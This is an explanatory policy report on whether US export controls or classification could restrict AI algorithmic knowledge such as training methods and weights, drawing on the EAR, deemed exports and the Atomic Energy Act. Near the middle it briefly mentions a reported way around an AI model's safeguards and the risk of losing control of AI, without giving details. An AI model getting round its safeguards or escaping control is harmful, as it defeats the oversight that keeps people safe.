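# Proposals to classify or export-control AI algorithmic knowledge

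## What counts as AI knowledge and which laws can restrict it

Algorithmic knowledge is information about how to build or improve AI systems, such as model designs, training methods and experimental results. It is separate from the chips used for computation and from the trained model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Some legislators, officials and researchers want governments to restrict algorithmic knowledge too, either by requiring a licence to share it with certain foreigners or by making it an official secret.

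The two most relevant parts of US law are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the classification system. The EAR, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, govern exports of civilian and "dual-use" goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military applications. Classification, the system behind labels such as "secret" and "top secret", rests mainly on a presidential order and applies to the government's own information. Neither was written with AI training methods in mind, and their reach depends a good deal on the form the knowledge takes.

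### One discovery in five forms

In a hypothetical case, researchers at a US company find a way to train a model of the same quality with a third less computation, and the company keeps the method secret. A training run that would have taken 90 days now takes 60, so the company can do one and a half times as much training in the same time with the same chips. A foreign rival that could not buy enough chips would gain as much from learning the method as from getting half again as many chips.

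It is less obvious what the rival would need to obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on AI chips and models, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first design an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations inside the model, and write it in code. At that point the model's outputs are largely meaningless. Developers then train the model by feeding large amounts of data through it while an optimisation algorithm adjusts numbers called weights, until the outputs become useful. The company's discovery can appear at several of these stages.

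AI knowledge may be a published idea. If a company's researchers post a paper, anyone can read how the method works, and the company cannot make it secret again.

Until then it is an unpublished technique. The content may be the same, but it is recorded in an internal memo and known to the few people who worked on it.

A reader of the memo might still fail to make the method work because they lack training know-how. This practical knowledge includes which settings keep a large run stable, what mixture of data suits the method, which variants the team tried and dropped, and what the early signs are that a run is going wrong. Staff may never write much of it down, and they take it with them when they change jobs.

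The method also exists as source code, the human-readable program that carries it out. A rival with a copy can run the method and study it.

The last item is the model weights, the numbers the company's model learned during training. Anyone who has them can run the model without knowing how the company trained it. A thief who took only the weights would have one good model but would still have to pay the full cost of training another.

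### How the Export Administration Regulations work

Congress authorized the present system in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the act empowers the Commerce Department, that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under it, and that the EAR centre on a list of restricted items, the Commerce Control List. Exporters work through the regulations in a set order, which BIS lays out in its guide *Steps for Using the EAR*.

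The exporter first determines whether the item is "subject to the EAR". "Item" includes software and technology as well as physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the phrase to nearly everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. The important exclusions for AI are published information and fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. An excluded item needs no licence and no further analysis in most cases. Many items that are subject to the EAR also need no licence.

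The next step is classification, which in export control means finding the item's place on the list and is unrelated to official secrecy. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Exporters may classify their own items, though they are responsible for mistakes, or they can ask BIS for a ruling. An item that matches no entry goes into a residual category called EAR99.

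The exporter then looks at destination and recipient. Every entry carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a table called the Country Chart lists these reasons by country. A cross in the relevant cell means the export needs a licence. EAR99 items skip the chart but are still subject to the later checks on embargoed countries, people and firms that BIS has barred, and forbidden uses such as weapons proliferation. BIS can also inform a single company by letter that it needs a licence for transfers that would not otherwise require one. Commerce sent such an "is-informed" letter to the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, covering its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this action as unprecedented.

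If one of these checks shows that a licence is required, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. If no exception fits, it applies to BIS for a licence.

In the example, the company might email its memo to a research partner in Germany. The memo is unpublished and of US origin, so it is subject to the EAR. No entry on the control list plainly fits a general method of saving computation, so the memo is classified as EAR99, and an ordinary German partner could receive it without a licence. The embargo would apply if the company sent the same email to a recipient in Iran.

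### "Technology", and the part of it that BIS controls

In its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "technology" more narrowly than in everyday use, as "information necessary for" developing, producing, using, operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing an item. The information can take any form, including speech, formulae, drawings, manuals, electronic files and anything a visitor can learn by looking. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, from design research to prototype testing. BIS treats AI models as software, and software is an item, so the company's memo and its engineers' know-how would both seem to be technology for developing an item.

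A general note to the control list, which appears in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, limits a list entry's control to technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. BIS reads "required" to mean only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance level, characteristic or function named in the entry.

The agency gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or above. With technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach no more than 399 MHz. Adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", so the control does not cover A, B and C, even though the manufacturer uses them in every unit.

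The compute-saving method does not clearly meet this test. Suppose BIS listed all models above some level of ability. The company could have reached that level without its discovery by running its chips for longer, so its lawyers could argue that the method reduces the compute needed to build a listed model but is not peculiarly responsible for what the model can do. BIS might answer that, for a developer with a fixed number of chips, the method is what brings the model up to the listed level. To avoid this dispute, BIS would have to list the method itself.

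The EAR therefore treats the five forms quite differently. The table shows how it treats each one in an ordinary transfer that involves no embargoed country or barred recipient.

| Form of the discovery | Likely position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Published idea | Outside the regulations |
| Unpublished technique | Subject to the EAR; probably EAR99, so no licence |
| Training know-how | The same, including when one engineer explains it aloud to another |
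| Source code | Subject to the EAR as software while unpublished; probably EAR99 |
| Model weights | Covered by ECCN 4E091 if the model is among the most advanced and its developer has kept the weights private; the government is not enforcing the entry |

A specialised method could fall under one of the few existing export-control entries for AI software. Cremean describes those entries as narrow and aimed at niche products, and finds that most AI controls so far concern hardware.

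Weights are the form of AI knowledge that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to list in general terms, under ECCN 4E091, which it created in January 2025. BIS said it singled out weights because basic architectures and supporting code are often already public or open to reverse engineering, which may be much easier than training a new set of weights. The Trump administration later adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to Mayer Brown, although the entry still appears in the agency's definitions. The agency's reasoning is sound for basic architectures, but it does not settle the case of a valuable method that a company has kept secret, which is what people who want to control algorithmic knowledge have in mind.

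### Deemed exports

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. If a company's researcher sketches a method on a whiteboard in San Francisco for a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the EAR treat the conversation as an export to China. Both showing someone the material and describing it to them count as a release. The rule does not cover compiled code, the machine-readable version of a program.

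Whether a conversation counts as an export depends largely on whether the listener is a "foreign person". The term excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and certain protected people, such as refugees and those with asylum. It covers everyone else, including the tourists, students, scholars and business visitors mentioned in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. So if the colleague at the whiteboard obtains a green card, the conversation is no longer an export, even though the colleague's citizenship has not changed.

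For people who remain foreign persons, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) goes by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, not their place of birth. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, as does a Chinese citizen who has since acquired permanent residency in Canada. A Canadian who later took up permanent residency in China would count as Chinese. Where the position is unclear, as it may be when someone appears to have links with a prohibited organisation, BIS's *Deemed exports* guidance directs officials to consider the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

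Similarly, if the company's London office explains the method to an Indian employee there, that counts as a "deemed reexport" to India, with some exceptions for regular staff.

A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same information to the person's country would need one. While the method remains EAR99, the whiteboard session is normally lawful. If BIS listed the method and required a licence for China, the company would have to obtain licences for its Chinese staff or keep them away from the work. A new entry for an AI technique would therefore affect hiring and how research teams are organised, as well as foreign sales. It would not restrict conversations among Americans and green-card holders in the United States, because the EAR do not treat those as exports.

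### Ordinary classification

Official secrecy rules restrict Americans, and the main ones are in Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify and must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must be owned by, produced by or for, or under the control of the US government, and it must belong to one of the order's listed categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

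The obstacle to classifying most AI research is the condition about government ownership and control. The company in the example paid for its own work and used its own chips, so no agency can classify the memo merely because the method is important. If the same researchers had found the method under a Defense Department contract, it could count as information produced for the government, and officials could classify it in any unpublished form, including the memo and the weights.

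The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information unless it clearly relates to national security. It is unclear how much this protects AI research, since a general improvement in training helps to build both translation tools and military systems.

Two statutes can bind even private inventors. The Atomic Energy Act controls a category of secret nuclear information called Restricted Data, and another law lets the government place secrecy orders on patent applications. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) ranked ten tools that the US government might use on AI for national security, from most to least likely. Export controls came third and secrecy orders sixth. A nuclear-style rule making AI research secret from the moment it was created came last, and they thought it very unlikely unless security concerns rose substantially.

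### Four positions

Supporters of export control want BIS to decide which foreigners may learn important AI techniques, either by adding entries to the control list or by writing to individual companies. Supporters of classification want secrecy rules that also bind Americans. The executive order does not cover private work, so their broader proposals need a new statute. Opponents of both approaches would leave AI research open because they think free publication helps science, and the country that leads in it, more than secrecy does. A fourth group accepts that some methods should stay secret but would have the companies that own them protect them through trade secret law and better security.

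Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if a government tried to restrict algorithmic knowledge. A rule would have to describe a compute-saving method clearly enough for an engineer to know what is forbidden, without also covering much of ordinary machine learning. American courts would have to accept a restriction on what scientists say and publish. An agency would have to detect knowledge passing through conversations and job changes, which leave no trace at a border. Even a rule that worked at home might fail if the same method were available from an allied country or passed to a foreign investor. The harm to research would depend on how much scientists now learn from one another's unpublished work. Laboratories in the targeted country, usually China, might fall behind or might find the method themselves.

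## The case for export controls on AI techniques

Supporters of export control start from the existing US controls on advanced chips. The United States accepts lost sales and friction with other governments to keep these chips out of Chinese data centres. Supporters argue that it makes little sense to accept these drawbacks and then let a Chinese laboratory obtain information that can substitute for the chips.

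### How a method can stand in for chips

Chips are unusually easy for the US government to restrict because few companies design them. In the last quarter of 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The same analysis credits China with advantages in data, manufacturing and skilled people, which US export rules can do little about.

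Chip controls work only to the extent that computing power determines what a model can do. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this link might be weakening. The largest training runs had reportedly disappointed several companies, while new "reasoning" methods, which let a model use more computation on each answer, were still producing gains. Caputo suggested that regulators monitor algorithmic innovation as well as computing. Supporters of technique controls go further and want the government to restrict the transfer of the most valuable methods.

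Supporters of controls reason that the amount of useful training a laboratory can do is roughly its number of chips, times the efficiency of its methods, times the length of the run. Suppose a rival with 100,000 chips obtains a method that triples training efficiency. Its chips can now do the work of 300,000 under the old method. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, the method has saved the rival the $6 billion it would have spent on 200,000 more chips. Customs inspections could not have caught the transfer, because a method can be shared without shipping anything.

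The effect on the American lead is less obvious. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. At that ratio, if the rival has 100,000 chips, the leader has 530,000. The table shows each side's stock as the number of chips it would need to do the same work with the old method.

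| Who has the method | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 530,000 | 100,000 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Leader only | 1,590,000 | 100,000 | 15.9 to 1 |
| Both | 1,590,000 | 300,000 | 5.3 to 1 |

A leak triples what the rival can build, so it undoes part of the effect of chip controls in absolute terms. The leader loses the extra lead that secrecy gave it, but keeps the relative lead that comes from its advantage in chips, because it uses the method too.

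The calculation also makes several generous assumptions:

- The method works as well on the rival's chips and at the rival's scale, and the rival has the training know-how to use it. If its engineers managed only a doubling, they would gain the equivalent of 100,000 chips instead of 200,000.
- The rival has nothing similar already. If its own methods had already doubled its efficiency by the same route, the secret would add only a factor of 1.5.
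- All the chips are used for training. If 40,000 of them are busy serving customers and gain nothing, the total rises to 220,000, not 300,000.
- The rival would not soon have found the method itself. If it was six months from doing so, the leak is worth 200,000 extra chips for half a year and nothing after that.

Finally, supporters argue that controlling methods would need no new kind of legal power. The EAR already cover emailed memos, whiteboard sessions and some services. BIS has warned Americans in guidance that they may need authorization to provide support that could help train AI models for companies headquartered in China. The guidance builds on existing rules about weapons and military-intelligence uses, so it does not cover ordinary commercial help, but supporters can fairly say that the government already regulates assistance and expertise.

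### From laboratory secrets to training data

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He estimated that better algorithms were improving the efficiency of AI training by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about three. On that estimate, a rival who obtained a year's worth of a leading laboratory's unpublished improvements would make roughly the gain in the example above. Aschenbrenner described security at the leading laboratories as far too weak to stop a determined state. He proposed much stricter security and eventually a government-led project, with no particular role for the Commerce Control List.

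In January 2025, US Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which would prohibit the export to China of any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. The bill expressly includes trade secrets in intellectual property, so the ban would cover unpublished training methods. Violators would face the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act, but the export section contains no licensing system and no exception for published work. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the senator's office lists two further prohibitions, on joint research with Chinese companies and on investment in Chinese AI.

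The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the legislative tracker LegiList shows no later action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The Hawley bill's definition of AI covers any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", including a payroll spreadsheet. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, conclude that it covers all software in existence. They add that the bill would count it as an export if a Chinese university downloaded code that an American researcher had posted publicly. A matching ban on imports would make it difficult for American companies to use PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, because engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed to it.

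These objections to the bill are strong, but they do not refute the substitution argument, and a narrower rule could avoid most of them. Cremean argues that regulators should keep considering AI controls under the 2018 act, write them narrowly and weigh them against their costs.

The most developed recent proposal concerns training data. AI companies now pay specialist firms to build simulated workplaces where a model practises a job, with tasks and automatic checks that score its attempts. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, cites reporting that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend more than $500 million a year with American data firms. Much of what they buy is know-how. For one set of evaluations, the data firm Mercor had 256 professionals, averaging nearly 13 years' experience, take five to ten days each to build simulated companies. By one industry count,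 four US firms hold more than 75 percent of the market.

Instead of changing the EAR, Dagher would extend a Justice Department programme that already stops data brokers from selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China. That programme rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. It excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so it misses most AI training data. Under Dagher's plan, the president would issue a new executive order and the department would write a rule on "AI development services". The rule would bar sales to listed Chinese developers and require vendors to find out who owns any other customer and what the data would train. Publicly available datasets would stay exempt, partly to avoid a constitutional challenge over free speech.

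Dagher concedes that some data will still reach China but argues that raising Beijing's costs is worthwhile anyway. Controls on data sales look easier to enforce than controls on conversations between researchers, because a few vendors sell to a few well-known customers and each sale leaves a contract and a payment. Violations of IEEPA are also covered by a whistleblower program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and the industry employs tens of thousands of contractors who could come forward.

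The evidence that these purchases matter to Chinese progress is thinner. It comes mainly from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Dagher quotes as saying that access to one vendor's environments played "a huge part" in two Chinese models. Some of the industry supports the general idea. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) writes for the data firm Scale AI that the company has turned down revenue from Chinese laboratories and that a dataset shows where American capabilities are heading. Scale sells to the US military, so it has a commercial reason to present itself as a loyal supplier.

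### Keeping a lead, preventing misuse and slowing development

Supporters of controls on AI techniques have different goals, and the rule they need depends on the goal.

Hawley and Dagher want to keep the United States ahead of China, which is the aim that export controls fit best. A control can target China alone, leaving Americans and allies free to share the technique, and it can expire once Chinese laboratories have caught up on that technique. Some leakage is tolerable because even delaying China helps the United States stay ahead.

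Preventing misuse is a different problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term for malicious or careless people causing catastrophic harm with AI, for example with biological weapons. The ratio in the table is irrelevant here, because if a dangerous model that once took 3,000 chips to train now takes 1,000, more groups can build one, however far ahead the leading company may be. Such a group might be American, and the EAR would let a US company freely explain the method to it. A rule against misuse would have to apply to everyone, but it could be limited to techniques that give a model dangerous abilities or remove its safeguards. Controls on access to finished models may serve this aim better. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was such a control, and the American Action Forum attributes it to concern about the models' cyber capabilities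 and a reported way around their safeguards.

A third group wants to slow the development of dangerous AI everywhere. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour an internationally coordinated halt. They rate the misuse risk of a US national race for advanced AI as low, but the risks of war and of losing control of the technology as high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict research that advances AI capabilities, and it cites the deemed-export rule as a precedent for governments limiting the spread of knowledge. The precedent is only partial, because the treaty would restrict the research itself as well as who may learn of it. An export control alone would still let the American company use its method to go from 530,000 chips' worth of training to 1,590,000.

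However, the aims of leading and slowing down can be combined. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes how Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls connect them. They expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and consider it dangerous enough to justify speed limits. In their view, the United States can safely slow its own laboratories only if China slows down as well.

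Rhodium models controls on chips and on renting computing power remotely. It estimates that robust enforcement would widen the US advantage in computing in 2027 from 6 times China's total to 12 times. If the American stock is the same in both cases, enforcement cuts China's in half. A leaked method that tripled efficiency would then let Chinese laboratories do one and a half times as much training as before the crackdown. American companies running at full speed could use the same method and keep their 12-to-1 advantage. Companies that had agreed to slow down would not be using all their computing power, so anyone who wants a negotiated or voluntary slowdown has a particular reason to worry about leaks.

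### Is the secret decisive, and can anyone contain it?

The case for controls holds only if a method is important enough to change what a rival can build and hard enough to obtain that a legal restriction would delay the rival.

Even supporters of tough controls disagree about how much techniques matter. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith said he expects computing power to be the decisive factor, partly because it lets companies run more experiments. If he is right, a company with plenty of chips can keep replacing the secrets it loses, and a stolen method goes out of date. But a laboratory that is short of chips has the most to gain from a result that it lacks the computing power to find by experiment. On Feith's view, then, technique controls are a lower priority than chip controls, but not pointless.

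DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provides evidence for both sides. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites its work on the H800, a chip that US rules restrict, as proof that better algorithms can overcome hardware limits, which supports the claim that methods substitute for chips. But the timing of DeepSeek's R1 model counts against the claim that governments can contain those methods. OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and DeepSeek released R1, which Gupta and Reddie describe as on a par with o1, in January 2025. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek used its models' outputs, so R1 may not have been an independent discovery. Either way, secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of about four months, and a licence requirement for memos and staff would probably not have lengthened it.

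Researchers also change jobs, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that confidentiality agreements do not stop them from taking general insights and practical skill with them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares AI with strong encryption, which the United States once treated as a munition, and expects the movement of experts to make controls largely ineffective over time. Supporters can answer that "over time" implies some delay. The American Action Forum similarly argues that Cold War controls on trade with the Soviet bloc delayed the bloc's technology but did not prevent it.

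Theft is a harder problem for the supporters. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage among the main ways China tries to make up for its shortage of chips. Export controls work on people who would otherwise transfer a method openly, such as a vendor with a Chinese customer or a company with a foreign research partner, but not on spies, who don't apply for licences. Aschenbrenner mainly feared that secrets would leak from poorly guarded laboratories, which is largely a security problem. Even the training-data proposal has this gap. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes a breach at Mercor, one of the firms whose sales Dagher wants to restrict, and suggests that the American advantage in specialised data is vanishing quickly.

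The realistic benefit of a technique control is therefore a delay, perhaps of months, in transfers that would otherwise have been lawful. The importance of that delay depends on whether self-improving AI will give the first country to achieve it a decisive lead or its effects will arrive gradually, a question Rhodium puts at the centre of the wider dispute over controls. If the lead is decisive, four months at the right moment could matter a great deal. If the effects are gradual, Chinese laboratories would probably have the method, or a similar one, before the delay made much difference.

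## The case for classifying AI research

Under an export control, the company with the compute-saving method could still explain it to any American or leave the memo on a poorly guarded server. Classification would address both problems. People who hold official secrets may share them only with others who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. They must also store the secrets under government rules, and they can go to prison for disclosing them. Classification therefore appeals to people who worry about theft or about misuse by Americans, and to those who want to stay ahead of China.

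Supporters have three measures in mind. The government could classify more of the AI research it pays for, which needs no new law. It could use its existing power to keep patent applications secret. Or Congress could pass a "born secret" statute, which would make certain AI research secret from the moment someone produced it, whoever they worked for. Only this statute would cover most of the work at the leading AI companies.

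### Research contracts and patents

An agency that funds AI research can use the contract to specify which results it will classify and to restrict the work to cleared staff and approved computers. However, private money funds most frontier research, so contract terms would matter much more if the government took over the leading projects, as Aschenbrenner proposed.

Patent law gives officials some power to keep private inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office screens applications and shows defence agencies any that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would do harm, the office issues a secrecy order, which delays the patent and forbids the applicant to reveal the invention. The order lasts for up to a year, and the government can keep renewing it. An applicant who defies it can lose the right to a patent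 and go to prison for up to two years. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation for losses from the order.

A secrecy order would not cover the compute-saving method, because the company has not applied for a patent. Patents normally require the inventor to publish how the invention works, so a company that can protect a training method by keeping it secret has little reason to apply. If agencies began to issue many secrecy orders on AI, companies would have another reason not to apply. The criminal penalty also applies only to people who know about the order, so another laboratory that found the same method independently could publish it.

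### How the Atomic Energy Act makes private work secret

The usual model for a broader law is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the two versions are the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information.

Congress made nuclear information secret according to its subject. Restricted Data means all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on using that material to produce energy, except data that the government has removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of who owns the data or who paid for the work.

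Restricted Data is secret automatically, and officials only have the power to release it. Under the executive order, by contrast, information is open until an official decides to classify it. Suppose a physicist with no government contract works out a better way to enrich uranium. The physicist's notes are Restricted Data as soon as they exist. The Act does not forbid the research, but it forbids the physicist to share the result with anyone without authorization. Quist points out that the physicist might even lose the right to possess their own work for lack of a clearance.

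The Department of Energy, which now runs the system, has made it less automatic for private work. Under 1998 regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide personally, and in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The Secretary first did so on 26 June 2001, for certain information about SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed it to make reactor fuel commercially. SILEX is probably the closest precedent for classifying a private AI method, since the government imposed secrecy on a civilian technology it had not invented. But SILEX fell within a category Congress had defined decades earlier, and no such category exists for AI.

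Companies can still use Restricted Data commercially. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the system at the time, began issuing permits that let firms use data with civil applications, provided their staff had clearances. It also created a limited "L" clearance for less sensitive material, alongside the full "Q" clearance. A permit did not guarantee that the work could continue. In the 1960s the commission asked four permit holders to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, another way of enriching uranium, and all four complied.

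The test for releasing data has become easier to meet. The 1946 Act allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence and security. In 1954 Congress changed the test to "undue risk", which left more room for judgement, and told the commission to review its secrets continuously. The 1998 regulations direct officials to release data if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, although Quist questions whether the Act allows such a generous standard.

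A person who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can be sentenced to life in prison. The maximum is ten years for someone who only had reason to believe the data would be used that way. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

In practice, the government has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. The government has sued only one private party that refused, the magazine *The Progressive*, in 1979.

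### When an AI model produces nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some of what AI models produce. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model's explanation of how to build a nuclear bomb may count as communicating Restricted Data, even if it is pieced together from public sources. They note that the government classified a bomb design that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, produced in 1976 using only public information.

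How the Act would apply depends partly on who holds the model. If a company runs a model on its own servers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers are Restricted Data. If the company releases weights from which anyone could extract the same information, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson add that a developer's public warnings about its models' nuclear knowledge could help prosecutors show that the developer had reason to expect harm.

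These are predictions about how judges would read the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act's procedure fits AI badly because a cabinet officer can sign a determination about one laser process, while a model can give thousands of different answers in a day. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a standard process for testing models before release. They also doubt that restricting information will remain useful if ordinary people can reconstruct nuclear secrets with AI.

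The Act would not cover the compute-saving method, because a general way to train models with less compute is not data about nuclear weapons, even if someone later uses it to train a model that can design one.

### What an AI statute would need

Congress would first have to define which information to classify. A law that copied the Atomic Energy Act's wording and covered all data on the design or training of AI systems would make ordinary university lectures secret. A narrower law might cover only unpublished methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed to train the most capable models. Congress faced a similar problem with Senator Brien McMahon's first atomic energy bill, of December 1945, which would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and the final Act controlled nearly all of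 this information.

An agency would also have to run the classification system, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that no existing agency has the authority to do so. American courts now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also do not think a president could safely rely on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies that the military needs. Congress could assign the work to the Energy Department, which has long experience with Restricted Data, or create a new agency.

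Either agency would have to move much faster than normal. According to Mark and Scher, an important rule usually goes through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review. That can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer the comments. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024, training would become about twice as efficient in 240 days. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from much of the process.

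Secrecy would also have to end quickly. If a Chinese laboratory published the compute-saving method, a born-secret law could leave Americans as the only people forbidden to discuss it. Congress could avoid this by ending secrecy automatically once someone else publishes a method, and by setting a short time limit for the rest. The one-year term of a patent secrecy order would be too long for many AI methods, since it is three times OpenAI's lead of about four months over DeepSeek in reasoning models.

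Clearances would probably cause the most trouble inside companies. Deemed-export rules don't apply to green card holders, but a security clearance normally requires US citizenship. If four of the ten people who developed the compute-saving method were not citizens, those four would have to stop working on it unless the agency made exceptions. The other six would have to wait for background checks before continuing.

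The statute would also have to specify what the company could sell. A nuclear power company sells electricity without revealing Restricted Data, and an AI company might similarly sell access to a model trained with a secret method, as long as customers could not work out the method from the model. Congress has already provided compensation for some losses caused by secrecy, through the Atomic Energy Act's awards for certain nuclear inventions that cannot be patented and the Invention Secrecy Act's separate compensation scheme. If an AI company could still use its method, a fair payment would be much less than the method's full value. It might cover lost licence fees, new security and the work of excluded staff.

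Finally, the company would need a way to challenge the agency. If it believed its method was routine engineering, it would have to argue this before judges or reviewers who could see the secret. They would have to rule within weeks, because a method could be obsolete by the end of an ordinary lawsuit. Even with these protections, the law would face the constitutional presumption against prior restraint.

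### What advocates have proposed

No detailed bill has become the standard proposal, but Mark and Scher come closest to a legal plan. They call research classification a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI, although they do not call it a priority. They want to keep AI methods from malicious groups and rival states, and they compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. They also suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped prevent non-state groups from obtaining nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence for secrecy, because a terrorist group with a perfect bomb design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

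*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an earlier plan that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department, focused instead on proposals for a new agency to license AI developers, criminal and civil liability, and export controls on the AI supply chain. Its executive summary does not propose classifying research or stopping scientists from publishing it. *Time* reported in March 2024 that the full plan urged officials to consider banning publication of powerful models' weights, which would restrict finished models but not methods.

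The plan is now mainly of historical interest. Harris and colleagues illustrated it with rules meant to ensure that anyone starting from scratch would need 18 months to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Within a year, anyone could download a model about as good. An AI secrecy law with fixed technical thresholds could become outdated just as quickly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This outright ban goes further than the Atomic Energy Act.

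The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and it needs the ban on research because more efficient methods would weaken that limit. If someone found a method three times as efficient, a legal run at the limit could do the work of an illegal run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Governments would check compliance with the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

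The treaty would not serve people who want secrecy to keep an American lead. The United States and China would run it together, and the draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might expose sensitive information.

There is less evidence that US officials have seriously considered a general secrecy law for AI. The best-known claim comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He said in interviews in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. His account is one participant's recollection of private meetings, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has disputed it. The government would have needed a new statute to classify privately funded work in this way.

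### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Some of the best evidence that scientific secrecy can work predates the Atomic Energy Act. In 1940, physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

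AI laboratories have secrets of this kind. A rival may abandon a promising training method that fails in early tests, unless it learns that another laboratory has made the method work at scale. A short message with that news could be more useful to the rival than a detailed paper on a method it already uses.

Nuclear secrecy had stronger support after the war because the 1946 Act gave the government ownership of fissile material and control of the plants that made it. A person who learned a secret usually had no way to use it. These controls still did not stop the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949 with help from spies.

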